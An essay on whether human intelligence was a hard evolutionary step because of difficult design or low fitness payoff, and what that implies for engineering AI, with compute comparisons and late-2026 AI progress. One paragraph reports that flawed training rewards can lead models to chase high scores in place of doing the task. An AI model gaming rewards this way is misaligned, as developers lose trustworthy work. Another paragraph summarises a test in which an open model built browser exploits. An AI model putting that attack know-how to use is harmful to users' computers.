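Dates can at best indicate how rarely an evolutionary step succeeds, not whether it rarely succeeds because workable variants almost never arise or because they almost never increase fitness. The origin of human-level intelligence could therefore have been a hard step even if such intelligence was not hard to design. Work on hard steps has concentrated on improbable combinations of parts. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention only in passing that the energy and parental care large brains require could make the wait even longer.

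Suppose a variant for greater intelligence is easy for evolution to find and, where it is useful, takes about 1,000 years (50 generations of 20 years) to appear and begin spreading. Suppose also that it is useful only to an animal with rich food, free hands and dependable help with its young, and that such an animal evolves on average once in 20 billion years on a planet like Earth. Intelligence would then be a hard step by Carter's definition, although nearly all of the wait would be for an animal that could benefit from it. On a planet where intelligence did evolve, the dates would look the same as if the design itself had been almost impossible to find.

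If intelligence became useful only after a predictable change, such as a rise in oxygen, it would have taken a long time to evolve even without any hard step. The low-payoff explanation is compatible with a long delay whether or not there was a hard step.

In an exchange of letters with Hanson in Inference (2022), the astronomer Charles Lineweaver argued for something close to the low-payoff explanation. Human-like intelligence did not evolve on separate continents that had no human ancestors, despite tens of millions of years of evolution. Lineweaver infers that there is no general evolutionary pressure towards it. But it may also have failed to evolve there because it was too hard to design, even if it would have been useful.

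Lineweaver also objects to asking how often "advanced life" evolves on other planets, because we know of only one species in that group. One might as well ask how often Asian elephants evolve. This is a good objection to expecting aliens that resemble people, but a weaker one to asking how often an ability evolves, since very different animals could in principle accumulate knowledge and develop technology, just as insects and birds both fly.

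Human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size within about two million years of their diet improving. This quick growth may not mean that greater intelligence was easy to evolve once it became worthwhile, because the selection effect also applies over these shorter periods. If hominin lineages typically lasted only a few million years, any lineage that reached human-level intelligence had to do so in that time, however unlikely it was.

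Lineages that did not lead to humans would be better evidence. If many of them had the food, hands and help with raising children that made a larger brain worthwhile, but still did not evolve high intelligence, that would point to difficult design. If hardly any had these advantages, low payoff would be the better explanation. Small-brained hominins such as *Homo naledi* are obvious candidates, but their fossils do not show how much food they could get or who helped to raise their children.

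## Which of evolution's obstacles an engineer also faces

An engineer doesn't have to wait for an animal with rich food, free hands and dependable help with its young. The evolution of human intelligence might therefore suggest that people can build AI, though its rarity might suggest that they will find it hard. Both inferences depend on how many of evolution's obstacles came from the difficulty of designing intelligence rather than from the constraints of animal life.

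### The evolutionary argument and its mirror image

*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), gives an early version of the optimistic argument, that anything that evolved shouldn't be too difficult for human technology to build. Moravec pointed to flight, which birds, bats and insects managed long before people did, and in which people then far surpassed them within a few decades. Weak engines caused much of the early trouble with aircraft, since with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. Moravec thought that AI was short of computing power in the same way, and that machines might match people within about a decade.

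That forecast was wrong, but it did not follow from evolution. The existence of birds shows that flight is possible, but it doesn't show when someone will build an aircraft. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a critique of a related paper, doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. It also suggested that existing computers could reach that level if someone programmed them well enough, which would make design the obstacle rather than computing power.

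The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the argument a more compact form, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. Evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom break this down further:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing it is not extremely hard for evolution.
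3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. The second is subject to an observation selection effect. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman illustrates this with sonar, which bats and dolphins use. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, but they would find intelligence on their planet however hard it was to evolve. The second premise therefore needs evidence other than human existence, such as the repeated evolution of clever animals.

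The third premise also requires some reason from outside biology to trust the ingenuity of engineers. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that anyone confident enough in programmers would expect them to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution, and so would not need the evolutionary argument. One alternative is to replace ingenuity with brute force by running an artificial version of evolution on fast computers, but Shulman and Bostrom doubted that there would be enough computing power to copy evolution's search directly.

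A sceptic can argue that because human-level intelligence is rare, workable designs for it must be hard to find. On this view, designs that are hard for evolution to find will also be hard for engineers, so AI will be difficult to build.

If the low-payoff explanation is right, the first step of this argument fails, because a trait can be rare without being hard to design. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) discusses a similar problem with proposals to enhance people, such as a drug that improves memory, and recommends asking why people have not already evolved that way if the change would be an improvement. One possible answer is that natural selection and people favor different things. A mediocre technician who could never design a car might still convert one into a device for collecting rainwater, because the car's designers were not trying to collect rain. Likewise, the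 rarity of intelligence is evidence of difficult design only to the extent that intelligence would have increased fitness.

### Rarity as evidence of difficulty

A small calculation shows how much the sceptic's case weakens. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that workable designs for human-level intelligence are hard to find, and 1/2 to the hypothesis that such intelligence has a low fitness payoff in nearly every lineage. The two hypotheses are independent, and either is enough to make intelligence rare.

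| Workable designs | Fitness payoff | Probability at the start | Intelligence would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to find | Low | 1/4 | rare |
| Hard to find | High | 1/4 | rare |
| Easy to find | Low | 1/4 | rare |
| Easy to find | High | 1/4 | common |

The sceptic is right that the rarity of intelligence is some evidence that its designs are hard to find. If designs are either easy or hard to find and the payoff is either high or low, there are four possible cases, which we can treat as equally likely at first. Rarity rules out the case with easy designs and a high payoff. Designs are hard to find in two of the three remaining cases, so the probability of difficult design rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

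If this person then learns that the payoff was low, only two cases remain, one with difficult design and one without, so the probability of difficult design falls back to 1/2. Low payoff would have made intelligence rare whether or not it was hard to design, so its rarity is no longer evidence of difficulty.

The probability falls no lower than where it started. Someone who began 90 per cent confident that designs for intelligence were hard to find would rise to about 95 per cent on learning that intelligence is rare, then return to 90 per cent on learning that it did not improve fitness.

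Nobody can be certain that the payoff was low. But if, before considering rarity, the evidence about food, childhood and slow breeding made low payoff 90 per cent likely instead of 50, rarity would raise the probability of difficult design only from 50 per cent to about 53.

### What becomes of each cost in a machine

Machines avoid some of the costs that keep large brains rare, but not all of them.

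| Cost for an animal | What becomes of it in a machine | Who bears what is left |
|---|---|---|
| Starvation when food runs short | An interruption when the power fails | The operator |
| A long childhood | Training, which many copies can share | The developer |
| Birth through a narrow pelvis | Disappears | Nobody |
| Few offspring | Disappears, because software is easy to copy | Nobody |
| Energy for each computation | Remains | The operator, and others who use the same power supply |

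An animal has to feed its brain through the worst part of the year, whereas a computer can save its work and shut down without harm. Its operator therefore only needs enough electricity on average. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that plentiful food has already relaxed this limit for many people. A change that gave someone more mental energy but burned more calories would have been dangerous for a hunter-gatherer, yet many people today, whose brains have the same design, would welcome it.

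Training an AI system, like raising a child, takes a lot of energy before the learner is useful. But Yudkowsky notes that people spend years at school duplicating what others have already learned, while a machine could pass on its skills by copying. If a skill takes 20 years to learn, teaching it to 1,000 people takes 20,000 years of learning. A developer could train one system for the equivalent of 20,000 years and copy it 1,000 times, which is still only 20 years of learning per copy. A way of learning that is too slow for an animal might therefore be fast enough for a machine.

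The earlier calculation of when a skill is worth learning multiplied the benefit by p^L, because some animals die during the L years they need to learn it. This factor also doesn't apply to a machine that learns in simulation, since it can make a fatal mistake and start again. If it learns in the real world, its mistakes may harm users or bystanders.

The pelvis limits how large a brain can be at birth, but a computer can fill a building. Even for people, Caesarean sections have partly removed this limit, and delaying more of the brain's growth until after birth would be much less risky now than it was for human ancestors. However, communication between the parts becomes a problem in a large machine. Yudkowsky observes that processors with slow connections have to use some of their computing power to reconstruct information that other processors already have.

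The grey ceiling has no direct equivalent for machines either, because it concerns how quickly a population can replace its dead. But an AI project can still fail if its funders give up on it. The relevant payoff is therefore its value to companies, governments or universities, which may pay for years of prototypes that earn nothing.

Energy per computation is the constraint that machines most clearly share with animals, but machines can tolerate using far more of it. The human brain uses 420 kilocalories a day, equivalent to a steady 20 watts, or about half a kilowatt-hour a day. An animal whose brain needed 1,000 times as much energy to do the same thinking would have to eat as much as about 170 people. A machine that needed that much energy would use just under $50 worth of electricity a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Excluding the price of the machine itself, that is less than many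 skilled workers earn in a day.

Engineers may be able to use inefficient designs that natural selection would reject at once, but the cost of energy still limits them. A machine that needed a million times as much energy as a brain would use nearly $50,000 worth of electricity a day, and few tasks would justify that.

### Whether engineering should be easier than evolution

Yudkowsky argues that any given advance in intelligence should be easier for engineers than for natural selection, partly because selection is slow and wasteful. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent (s = 0.03) has only a 6 per cent chance (2s) of spreading through the population. If it does spread, it takes roughly 2 ln(N)/s generations, or 875 in a population (N) of half a million. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that every 2 per cent improvement to car engines since the Model T had taken a thousand generations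 to adopt, with only a 4 per cent chance of being adopted at all.

Engineers also have foresight. They can hold a whole design in mind, work backwards from its purpose, and correct faults before building anything, so they can reach designs such as the wheel that evolution almost never produces. Yudkowsky therefore expects mutation and selection to get stuck where people could carry on, rather than the reverse. Shulman likewise treats the difficulty of evolving something as an upper limit on the difficulty of engineering it, and cites fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilisation.

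Evolution also has advantages over engineers, however, most obviously the number of attempts it can make. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today, and each is a small trial of a nervous system. Engineers can test far fewer designs, so they depend on learning something from each attempt. Foresight doesn't help to open a combination lock that gives no sign of progress, and a billion people trying numbers at random would open it sooner than one genius. If finding a design for intelligence were like opening that lock, evolution could have succeeded where engineers would fail.

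Most of the evidence suggests that partial designs for intelligence are of some use. Fruit flies and guppies improved by small steps under selection, and several lineages separately evolved the abilities of a crow or an ape. The step from an ape's abilities to a human's happened only once, so it is harder to rule out a stretch there in which partial designs brought no improvement that selection could favor or an engineer could measure.

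Animals also evolved in a ready-made environment, whereas an engineer who wants to evolve or train an intelligent system has to provide one. Robots can use the real world, but events there can't be sped up, and Shulman and Bostrom think that repeating important evolutionary developments this way might take millions of years. A simulation can run faster, but simulating the world down to its smallest physical details would take far more computing than is feasible.

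Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such accuracy is necessary. In nature, selection favors many traits besides intelligence, such as fast reflexes, and many animals die before they can benefit from learning. An artificial environment could focus on abstract reasoning, with problems that get gradually harder. Whether that would be enough depends on how much of general intelligence comes from dealing with a messy world. We can't learn this from evolution, because every intelligent animal grew up in such a world.

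Natural selection also used its enormous number of trials inefficiently. Much of the selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites. The same lethal mutations keep recurring, and natural selection cannot use the results of one mutation to predict the effects of a similar one. Engineers avoid these inefficiencies. They can also run a computer on mains electricity without first having to develop the chemistry that powers cells. Shulman and Bostrom expect the gain in efficiency to be very large, but they could not tell whether an engineered search would be a hundred thousand times more efficient than natural selection or ten trillion trillion times.

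So Yudkowsky's claim is a reasonable expectation, but it can have exceptions. Shulman allows that the speed-up from intelligent search may vary between problems. Bostrom and Sandberg warned in 2008 that evolution had often achieved with primitive means what people could not do with the most advanced technology.

The claim is also about how hard each advance is, not when engineers will catch up, since evolution started hundreds of millions of years earlier. Computers have been closing that gap quickly. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that their capacity to handle information was growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems had during their evolution. More capacity does not in itself make a design better, but it lets engineers try designs that would once have been too slow to test.

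Yudkowsky draws a more specific conclusion from the course of human evolution. If engineers took 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see them need another 90 to reach the level of modern humans, because evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. The two species' brains share most of their architecture, so Yudkowsky compares the final stage to icing a cake.

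Comparing brains supports this better than comparing dates. Under the hard-steps model, one step since the split from chimpanzees could have been extremely difficult even if it looks quick. An AI might also match *Homo erectus* on many tasks without resembling it, in which case the evolutionary sequence would be a poor guide to what comes next. Yudkowsky accepts this last point and says that a 90-year delay would suggest the engineers had built that kind of AI.

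### When high costs come from poor design

Payoff depends partly on design, although the calculation with four equally likely cases treated the two as independent. A brain's design affects how much energy it needs for a given amount of thinking, how large a skull it requires and how long it takes to learn. If a better design had given chimpanzees human abilities with no more brain tissue and no longer a childhood, hardly any of the disadvantages described so far would have applied. Perhaps intelligence seldom increases fitness because evolution has not produced an efficient version of it. In that case, evidence of low payoff is partly evidence of difficult design, and the sceptic's argument regains some strength.

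Suppose again that there is an even chance that designs are hard to find, but that low payoff has a probability of 3/4 if they are and 1/4 if they are not. The rarity of intelligence then raises the probability of difficult design from 1/2 to 4/5, and learning that the payoff was low reduces it only to 3/4. If the payoff was instead low for a reason unrelated to brain design, the probability would return to 1/2, as before. The probability of difficult design therefore depends on which disadvantages of high intelligence a better design could have reduced.

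The earlier formula for a skill's value can help separate them. The skill again raises reproductive success by up to 10 per cent, and the brain tissue behind it lowers reproductive success by 4 per cent. A better design might reduce that loss to 1 per cent, or let the animal learn the skill in two months instead of two years.

| Invented animal | Original design | Tissue a quarter as costly | Learns in two months |
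|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived (50% survive each year) | −1.5% | +1.5% | +4.9% |
| Heavily hunted (5% survive each year) | −4.0% | −1.0% | +2.1% |
| Long-lived (90% survive each year), but can use only a third of what it learns | −1.3% | +1.7% | −0.7% |
| Has no use for the skill | −4.0% | −1.0% | −4.0% |

For three of these animals, one of the two improvements would make the skill worth having. Even heavy predation does less harm to a fast learner, so its effect depends on the animal's design as well as its environment. But no design can help an animal that has no use for the skill, like an adult *Sacculina* inside its crab. A lack of hands, or of food that takes skill to find, therefore explains rarity without implying anything about design. Energy use, childhood and difficult births are more ambiguous, because a more efficient brain would use less energy, shorten childhood and make births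 easier.

This is a serious objection to treating low payoff and difficult design as separate, but it doesn't follow that engineers will have the same trouble. Evolution needed a design efficient enough for an animal, while engineers can use a less efficient one. A design that needs too much energy for any animal might be excellent for a data centre, since on the figures above a machine could use 1,000 times as much energy as a brain and still be affordable.

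Some efficient designs may also be impossible for an organism to grow. Bostrom and Sandberg explain that DNA codes for proteins, which have to work in watery cells using fairly weak chemical forces. Evolution could hardly have added fast silicon chips to a brain, however useful they would have been. If animals' brains use so many resources because of what cells are made of, that is little evidence of how hard it is to find good algorithms.

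Low payoff can also prevent evolution from finding better designs. If a variant's advantage falls from 1 per cent to 0.001 per cent, its chance of spreading also falls about a thousandfold. In the earlier example, with 100,000 births and one new carrier per generation, the expected wait for a variant that spreads grows from 50 generations to 50,000. Shulman and Bostrom add that later improvements often depend on earlier ones, so weak selection delays the whole series. Efficient designs might therefore be absent only because selection for them was weak.

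This reply is stronger for some kinds of efficiency than for others. Nearly every animal with a brain would benefit from neurons that used less energy, so selection has had hundreds of millions of years and an immense number of animals to find them. Moravec noted that where researchers had traced the wiring of simple nervous systems, they found clever, economical circuits. He thought this unsurprising because every redundant neuron uses energy. If cells could easily compute with far less energy, some lineage would probably have evolved to do so.

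Some better methods of thinking are useful only in a large brain. Yudkowsky compares them to an innovation that costs a million dollars and makes a company 1 per cent more efficient, which is a terrible investment for a company worth ten million and a great one for a company worth a billion. In a lineage with brains the size of a spider's, such improvements would help so little that they would not evolve. Since few lineages have had large brains, selection has had few chances to improve these methods, and they are the ones that matter most for human-level intelligence.

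Human evolution sets an upper limit on how inefficient these methods must be. Yudkowsky points out that, with better algorithms, getting from an australopithecine to a modern human took roughly a threefold increase in brain size, not a hundredfold one. The resulting brain runs on 20 watts, so human-level intelligence does not inherently need a vast amount of energy, whatever kept other animals from evolving it.

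### Difficulties peculiar to natural selection

Some obstacles, such as fitness valleys, hinder natural selection much more than they hinder an engineer. This weakens the sceptic's second step, which infers that what is hard for evolution is also hard for engineers.

Bostrom and Sandberg give the human appendix as an example. It has little function and easily becomes infected, so our ancestors would probably have been better off without it. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection can't remove it by shrinking it gradually, whereas a surgeon can remove it in one operation.

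Natural selection also has to build complicated organs in sequence. If variant B is useful only to animals that already have variant A, then B has little advantage until A is common, and a variant C that needs both has little advantage until B is common too. Yudkowsky concludes that stronger selection can speed up each stage, but the stages must still happen in order. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a calculation in which a mutation with an advantage of 0.1 per cent takes 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 members of a population to half of them. An engineering team can design and install A, B and C together.

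Other difficulties would affect any method of search. Moravec pointed out that the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, in technology as in biology. With 20 parts and ten options for each, there are 10²⁰ combinations. If the design divides into four units of five parts that can be perfected separately, there are only 100,000 combinations to try for each unit, or 400,000 altogether, plus some work to fit the units together. Moravec added that a modular design will probably use more parts than the best possible one and be less efficient. These drawbacks would burden an animal but are often acceptable in a machine.

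How far intelligence can be divided up like this depends on intelligence itself, so it affects engineers as well as evolution. If memory, planning and language can each be improved and tested alone, both have a manageable task. If none of them is much use until all the others work, both face something closer to the full 10²⁰ combinations, and foresight helps only engineers who already understand how the parts fit together.

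The implications for AI also depend on which step in evolution was difficult. Shulman notes that AI designers do not need to invent multicellular life, because they already have computers. He and Bostrom think it unlikely that lucky geology or a lack of meteor impacts corresponds to any serious problem in AI. They are less sure about neurons. Models of single neurons predict their behaviour impressively well, but might still leave out something subtle and important that was very hard to evolve.

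Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could get stuck in an early dead end, as a lineage might with the wrong kind of nervous system, although people can abandon one approach and start on another more easily than evolution can. Companies that have invested heavily in one kind of system might still be slow to switch, particularly if it kept improving for a while.

Engineers also have to decide what to reward, a problem natural selection did not have. An AI system succeeds by doing well on whatever its developers measure, while an animal has to cope with everything that happens in its life. Developers can therefore make rapid progress on their own tests, as they did in chess, and still miss general intelligence for a reason unrelated to why it is rare among animals.

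Machines don't need food in winter or a mother's care, and an unfinished design doesn't have to give them an advantage. If engineers tried several different approaches and still couldn't produce the abilities that other animals lack, the most likely explanation would be that those abilities are hard to design by any method.

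## What building AI has shown so far

In 1976 Moravec had to judge how hard intelligence would be to build by looking at birds, bats and computers that could do very little. Engineers have since built machines that researchers can test directly. These machines are better evidence of how hard the engineering is, but they are a poorer guide to how hard intelligence was to evolve, because much of their knowledge comes from text that people wrote.

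### Abilities and failures in late 2026

The most capable systems are large language models. Developers first train a model to predict text, one short piece at a time. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as solving science problems or writing computer programs and gets a reward when it does well.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on some of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. A week later, the company announced the model's proof that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop in finite time a singularity, a point at which the solution breaks down. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), roughly 10,000 agents worked on the problem, at a cost of millions of dollars.

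Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of how well AI can attack software. Software companies often publish security fixes before users have received them, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, did this for six recent versions of the Firefox web browser, at about $1,000 each. Without human help, it built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome, though they think a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

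Other failures come from what developers reward. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, describes how the AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models in thousands of practice environments. If an environment's reward is flawed, intensive training can make a model misbehave or pursue a high score instead of doing the task. The report links some recent incidents to faulty environments.

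Machines can now prove theorems and write software, abilities that evolution is known to have made possible only once, in humans. These abilities are far beyond those of a crow or a chimpanzee, but they do not yet amount to human-level intelligence as defined at the start, since the systems work inside a civilisation that people built and maintain.

### How much computing evolution used

Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2012 how fast a computer would have to be to replay the evolution of nervous systems. They assumed that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, for a total of 10²⁴, and multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals. The computer would have to simulate these 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year.

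The answer depends on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, and a very detailed one about ten billion. Models that treat many neurons as a unit might need only one operation per second for each neuron. Shulman and Bostrom gave a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one seems to be a mistake:

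neurons × operations per neuron per second × speed-up = 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴

The lower bound should therefore be 1,000 times the published one. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the whole replay would take at least 3 × 10⁴¹ operations.

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra reached almost the same total with a different calculation, as part of a forecast of when AI might transform the world. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes the calculation. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, which performs about 10⁴ operations per second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would perform 10²⁵ operations per second, or 10⁴¹ operations over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons.

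The agreement is partly luck. Shulman and Bostrom's total would have been 1,000 times larger if they had used their "very simple" neuron for the lower bound instead of the option that needs the least computation.

Sempere objects that both totals leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. This might add very little if something like the video game Minecraft were enough, or an enormous amount if it took a whole planet with realistic weather. Shulman and Bostrom point to a possible reduction, since testing whether an animal is competent may take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime.

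### What engineers used instead

Training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. This is the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI. Many leading models needed less. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art.

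Comparing a single training run with the whole of evolution would be unfair, because the evolutionary total includes every failure, while the figure for a training run leaves out the many experiments developers run beforehand. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less computing to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably more to develop when experiments are included.

A generous upper limit avoids this problem. *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 were equivalent to 20.2 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second. If all these chips had run at full speed for a year, solely for AI research, they would have performed about 10³⁰ operations.

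| Computation | Total operations | Compared with the largest known training run |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying neural evolution, highest estimate | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 6 trillion trillion times |
| Replaying neural evolution, corrected lowest estimate | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 600 trillion times |
| Cotra's estimate for evolution | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion times |
| All AI chips sold through 2025, for one year | 10³⁰ | 2,500 times |
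| Largest known training run | 5 × 10²⁶ | the same |
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁴ | one five-hundredth |

All those chips together would need about 80 billion years to perform 10⁴¹ operations. Chips sold in 2026 have raised the total, and some developers may have made larger training runs than any reported, but neither could come close to closing the gap. Engineers evidently did not have to repeat evolution's search. This matters because Shulman and Bostrom expected that even a century of steady improvement in computers would not provide enough computing power for it.

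The last row of the table uses Cotra's assumption that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. By this measure, training a leading model takes an amount of computation much closer to that of one person growing up than to that of evolution. Cotra included a scenario based on a person growing up, but put the requirement at about 10²⁸ operations because Cotra expected machines to learn less efficiently than people. According to Epoch AI's summary of the forecast, Cotra gave this scenario a weight of only 5 per cent, against 10 per cent for the evolutionary one.

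### General methods and scale

Engineers needed so much less computing partly because they don't search blindly. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. Someone who changed one parameter at a time, as a mutation changes one gene, would need 100 billion tests to learn which changes help. The standard training method calculates, for all the parameters at once, whether raising or lowering each would reduce the model's errors, using about as much computing as three tests. It then adjusts all of them slightly and repeats the calculation on new data.

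The same method improves a model's prediction of a proof, a recipe or a computer program, so engineers did not have to design each ability separately. Much of the progress has come from applying it on a larger scale. According to Epoch AI figures cited in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the computing power available for training the largest models has grown by a factor of about 3.6 each year.

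Better designs have mattered almost as much. On the same figures, better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three every year. Cotra had expected gains of about 30 per cent a year, based mainly on a study of image recognition. Over five years, that rate compounds to less than a fourfold gain, while tripling every year gives a 243-fold gain. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, even thinks that a developer might stay among the leaders without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run.

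This is fairly direct evidence on design difficulty. For language models, the equivalent of U, the chance that a new workable variant arises, has been high, since engineers have kept finding helpful changes faster than a careful forecaster expected. But finding them has taken a lot of computing. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments use so much of it.

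Progress has also been fairly smooth. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training, with lower values being better. The loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. It stayed at 0.279 for three consecutive models in 2024 and early 2025, but their scores on a broad set of tests kept rising. If language models had reached the equivalent of a wide fitness valley, more effort should have brought no measurable improvement for a long period, and no such period is visible in these years.

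This evidence also has a mild selection effect, because people study the progress of language models because this approach worked. Many other approaches have stalled in the fifty years since Moravec's forecast. The recent record shows that at least one smooth path exists, which is enough for an engineer, but it doesn't show that such paths are common. The successes of different companies also aren't independent. Like elephants and apes, their models share most of their design through common ancestry, and they learned from much of the same text.

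### Learning from text that people wrote

Evolution had no intelligent examples to copy, whereas a language model is trained on trillions of words written by people, including explanations, arguments, proofs and records of people solving problems. A student who learns calculus in a year has not shown that calculus was easy to invent. Similarly, 10²⁶ operations may be what it takes to learn from existing intelligence, which took evolution and human culture far more computation to produce.

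This is the most serious objection to using AI as evidence about evolution, and it is largely correct. A design that learns well from human text would have been useless to an ape, because there was no text. We can therefore infer little from the success of language models about how likely an ape's descendants were to evolve language, or how many planets with life ever produce a species that writes. Even the Hard Intelligence hypothesis is compatible with a machine that learned from humans, evolution's one success.

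Designs that support abilities like mathematics aren't limited to close copies of the human brain, even if all of them need human text to get started. Language models can do mathematics, although they run on silicon chips, have never had bodies and learn differently from animals.

Dependence on human text is a much weaker objection to forecasts about AI, because the text already exists and developers can use it. An ability that a machine can learn from written examples need not be hard to engineer, even if it was hard to evolve. People also depend on knowledge passed down by others. A child who grew up without language or teaching would not prove theorems either, despite having the brain that evolution produced.

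Not all of a model's ability comes from imitating text. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, with losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902. But they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability, according to 机器之心. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them, with a loss of 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Kaplan argues from this comparison that the loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The o-series models evidently gained a lot from practice, and the Navier–Stokes proof shows that a model can reach results that nobody had written down for it to copy.

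Still, these models learned from text before they began to practise, and people designed many of the exercises. A test that avoided the objection would be to train a system without human text or demonstrations and see whether it developed language and mathematics. If it did so with around 10²⁶ operations, that would be strong evidence that an efficient search can find intelligence easily.

### Data, energy and bodies

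Language models need far more text than people do. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread about Anthropic's disclosure, Vladimir Nesov guessed that some of the company's Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters at each step and learned from about 60 pieces of text per parameter. That would be 27 trillion pieces, or roughly 20 trillion words. Someone who took in words at reading speed, three or four per second, for 16 hours a day would reach about 1.5 billion words by the age of 20 and would need about 270,000 years to reach 20 trillion.

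The guess could be far off, and people also learn from what they see and touch, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. But even a hundredth of that reading would take far longer than any animal lives. By the earlier calculation, a skill that took this long would never be worth learning. Engineers have therefore found a design for some human abilities, but natural selection could not have used it. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to find a design that learns as much from a single childhood, and that matters more for explaining why intelligence is rare among animals.

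Energy use differs in a similar way. According to Epoch AI, a data centre in New Carlisle that serves Anthropic has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. That is as much power as 55 million human brains use, or about 1.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need at least 22 million kilowatt-hours, more than 6,000 times the roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours a human brain uses in its first 20 years.

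Chips rarely reach their rated speed, so the real difference is larger. But at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 22 million kilowatt-hours costs only $2.2 million, which is little for a company that can sell the model to millions of people. Divided among 10,000 copies of the model, the energy comes to 2,200 kilowatt-hours each, less than a growing brain uses.

The successes described here all took place on computers, so physical skill has to be considered separately. A written account of tying a knot leaves out most of what the fingers do, so text helps a robot much less than it helps a program that does mathematics. The robot has to learn the rest from demonstrations, simulation or its own attempts.

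Skilled movement is common among animals, including many with brains as small as a goldcrest's, but mathematics appeared in only one species. If robots take longer to match a goldcrest's skill at moving than language models took to prove new theorems, then an ability's rarity in evolution will have been a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer.
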